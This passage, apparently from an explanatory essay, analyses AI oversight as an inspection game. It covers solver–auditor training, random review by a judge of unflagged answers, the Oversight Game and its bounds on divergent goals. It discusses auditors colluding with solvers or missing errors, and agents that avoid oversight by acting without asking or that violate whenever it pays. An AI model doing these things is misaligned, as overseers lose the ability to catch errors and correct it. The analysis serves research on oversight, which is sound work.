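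Each method in the main comparison had a single training run, and the published margins of error cover variation between problems, not between runs. Hazan reported a reduction of about 32% in wrong programs in May, compared with 52% in the November version of the paper, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on details of the set-up.

The experiment never systematically varied the cost of an audit, so it doesn't show what happens when that cost rises. A direct experiment would charge the auditor a fee for every test it writes and raise the fee from one run to the next. The inspection game predicts that wrong programs would become more common while the rate of testing stayed about the same.

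It also does not demonstrate the predicted cycle of violations and auditing. The two models took turns and the rewards kept changing, and either could hide or dampen a cycle. The commenter on Hazan's post suggested freezing the rewards once the solver was doing well, then continuing to train to see whether the good behaviour would last.

### Sending unflagged answers to a judge

During training, the experimenters always knew which programs were wrong. Some of the eight reward sets penalized the solver for bugs that the auditor had missed. Most overseers can't do that, and the experimenters couldn't have done it either for a task such as legal advice, where no set of tests can establish whether an answer is right.

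Agarwal and colleagues propose a different procedure for such tasks but haven't tested it in an experiment. The auditor reads every answer and flags the ones it thinks are wrong. An expensive but more reliable judge, such as a human expert, then reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens after the solver and auditor have finished, and neither can see it. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward.

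If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers, every wrong answer has at least a 5% chance of review, even if the auditor never flags anything. Staying silent therefore doesn't guarantee that an error escapes review, whether the auditor is lazy, incompetent or colluding with the solver.

This doesn't guarantee deterrence. With the factory's payoffs and a perfect judge, the deterrence threshold is 10%. An auditor that flags 60% of wrong answers raises their chance of review to 62%. If the auditor stops flagging answers, the chance drops to 5% and the solver is better off cheating. The random share would have to exceed 10% to deter the solver without the auditor.

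A bad auditor can even make honesty riskier than cheating. If it flags half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, 52.5% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones go to the judge. A judge that detects 80% of errors and mistakenly marks 10% of correct answers as wrong would then punish 5.25% of all correct answers but only 4% of all wrong ones.

The random share also lets the overseer estimate how many errors the auditor is missing. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds that 80 of those are wrong. The judge also reviews 45 of the other 900 and finds 2 errors. Each of these 45 stands for 20 answers, so the auditor has probably missed about 40 errors, and about 12% of all answers are wrong. Dividing the errors found by the answers reviewed would give 57%, which is too high because the judge sees mostly flagged answers. The estimate is rough, since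 one more error among the 45 would raise the estimate of missed errors from 40 to 60.

The ministry that paid a separate agency for river inspections would face the same problem of checking the inspectors. Agarwal and colleagues compare their answer to a model by the economist David Rahman, in which somebody occasionally commits a violation on purpose to see whether the monitor reports it. Random review works without planted errors but requires a judge whom the overseer can trust. The commenter on Hazan's post thought this requirement was the approach's main weakness, because in the hardest alignment cases nobody can check the answer.

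### When the AI and the overseer share a goal

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) starts from a cooperative relationship between an AI agent and a human. The agent proposes an action and chooses whether to go ahead ("play") or defer to the human ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The agent can therefore prevent intervention by playing, much as a factory could if it were allowed to turn inspectors away.

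This arrangement is safe if the two sides' interests are close enough. Overman and Bayati assume a potential game, which means that when either player alone changes its behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared score. They also assume that being asked more often brings the human no benefit beyond what the shared score includes.

Under these assumptions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the human can't lose. The agent gains only if the shared score rises. The human's payoff then rises by the same amount, plus whatever the human gains from being asked less, which is never negative.

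The factory game does not satisfy the first assumption. As the two sides respond to each other, they cycle through its four outcomes, and each move benefits the side that makes it, by 1, 95, 9 and 5 in turn. A shared score would have to rise by 110 over the cycle and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

The simplest way to satisfy the assumptions is to give both players the same reward, which removes the conflict between them by design. The reward includes a large penalty for any unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

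Overman and Bayati tested this version with two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human. In one scenario, a user wants to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Across ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at about 99% of the risky steps and 4% of the safe ones, and the simulated human learned to oversee at almost the same steps. Both copies already asked or oversaw at about 85% of risky steps before training, so much of what they learned was to stop interrupting safe ones. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but neither had anything to gain by avoiding oversight, and no real people took part.

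In the smart lock scenario, choosing the guests without checking has an 80% chance of causing a loss of 40, or 32 on average, while asking and overseeing carry a combined penalty of 6. If that penalty rose above about 32, the pair would stop checking this step and accept the risk. Unlike in an inspection game, less checking would not make the agent's proposals more dangerous, because they come from a fixed model that doesn't respond to the amount of checking.

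Shared goals don't help if the players can't communicate. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, extends the model to an agent and a human who each know something the other doesn't. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf that its sensors show is about to collapse. The human operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. She values the quick grab at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so its expected value to her is 49 and she would let the robot go ahead.

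If she treats a request for oversight as routine, it won't change her mind. The robot expects this, so it brings down the shelf without asking, to avoid the burden of a request. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she knows to stop it when it asks. Tong shows that even if she ignores the robot's requests at first, it can earn her attention later by asking only when there is danger. Otherwise, she has to learn from accidents. How best to combine these two ways of learning over many rounds is an open problem.

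The guarantee weakens quickly if the players' goals diverge. Overman and Bayati prove that when each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, an agent that gains by playing can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each step's reward has relative to the step before. In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a grid with patches of lava. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 200, which equals the loss from four steps into the lava. The agent learned to avoid the lava completely, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

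An agent with the factory's payoffs would gain 1 from an action that lowers the human's payoff by 100. It would never ask, and since the human can't override it, the human would never monitor and the agent would violate every time. Overman and Bayati designed their model for overseers who trust an agent too much or can't keep up with it, not for agents that try to escape control. To deter such an agent, the overseer would have to review more than a fraction g/p of the actions it took without asking, and penalise the harmful ones.
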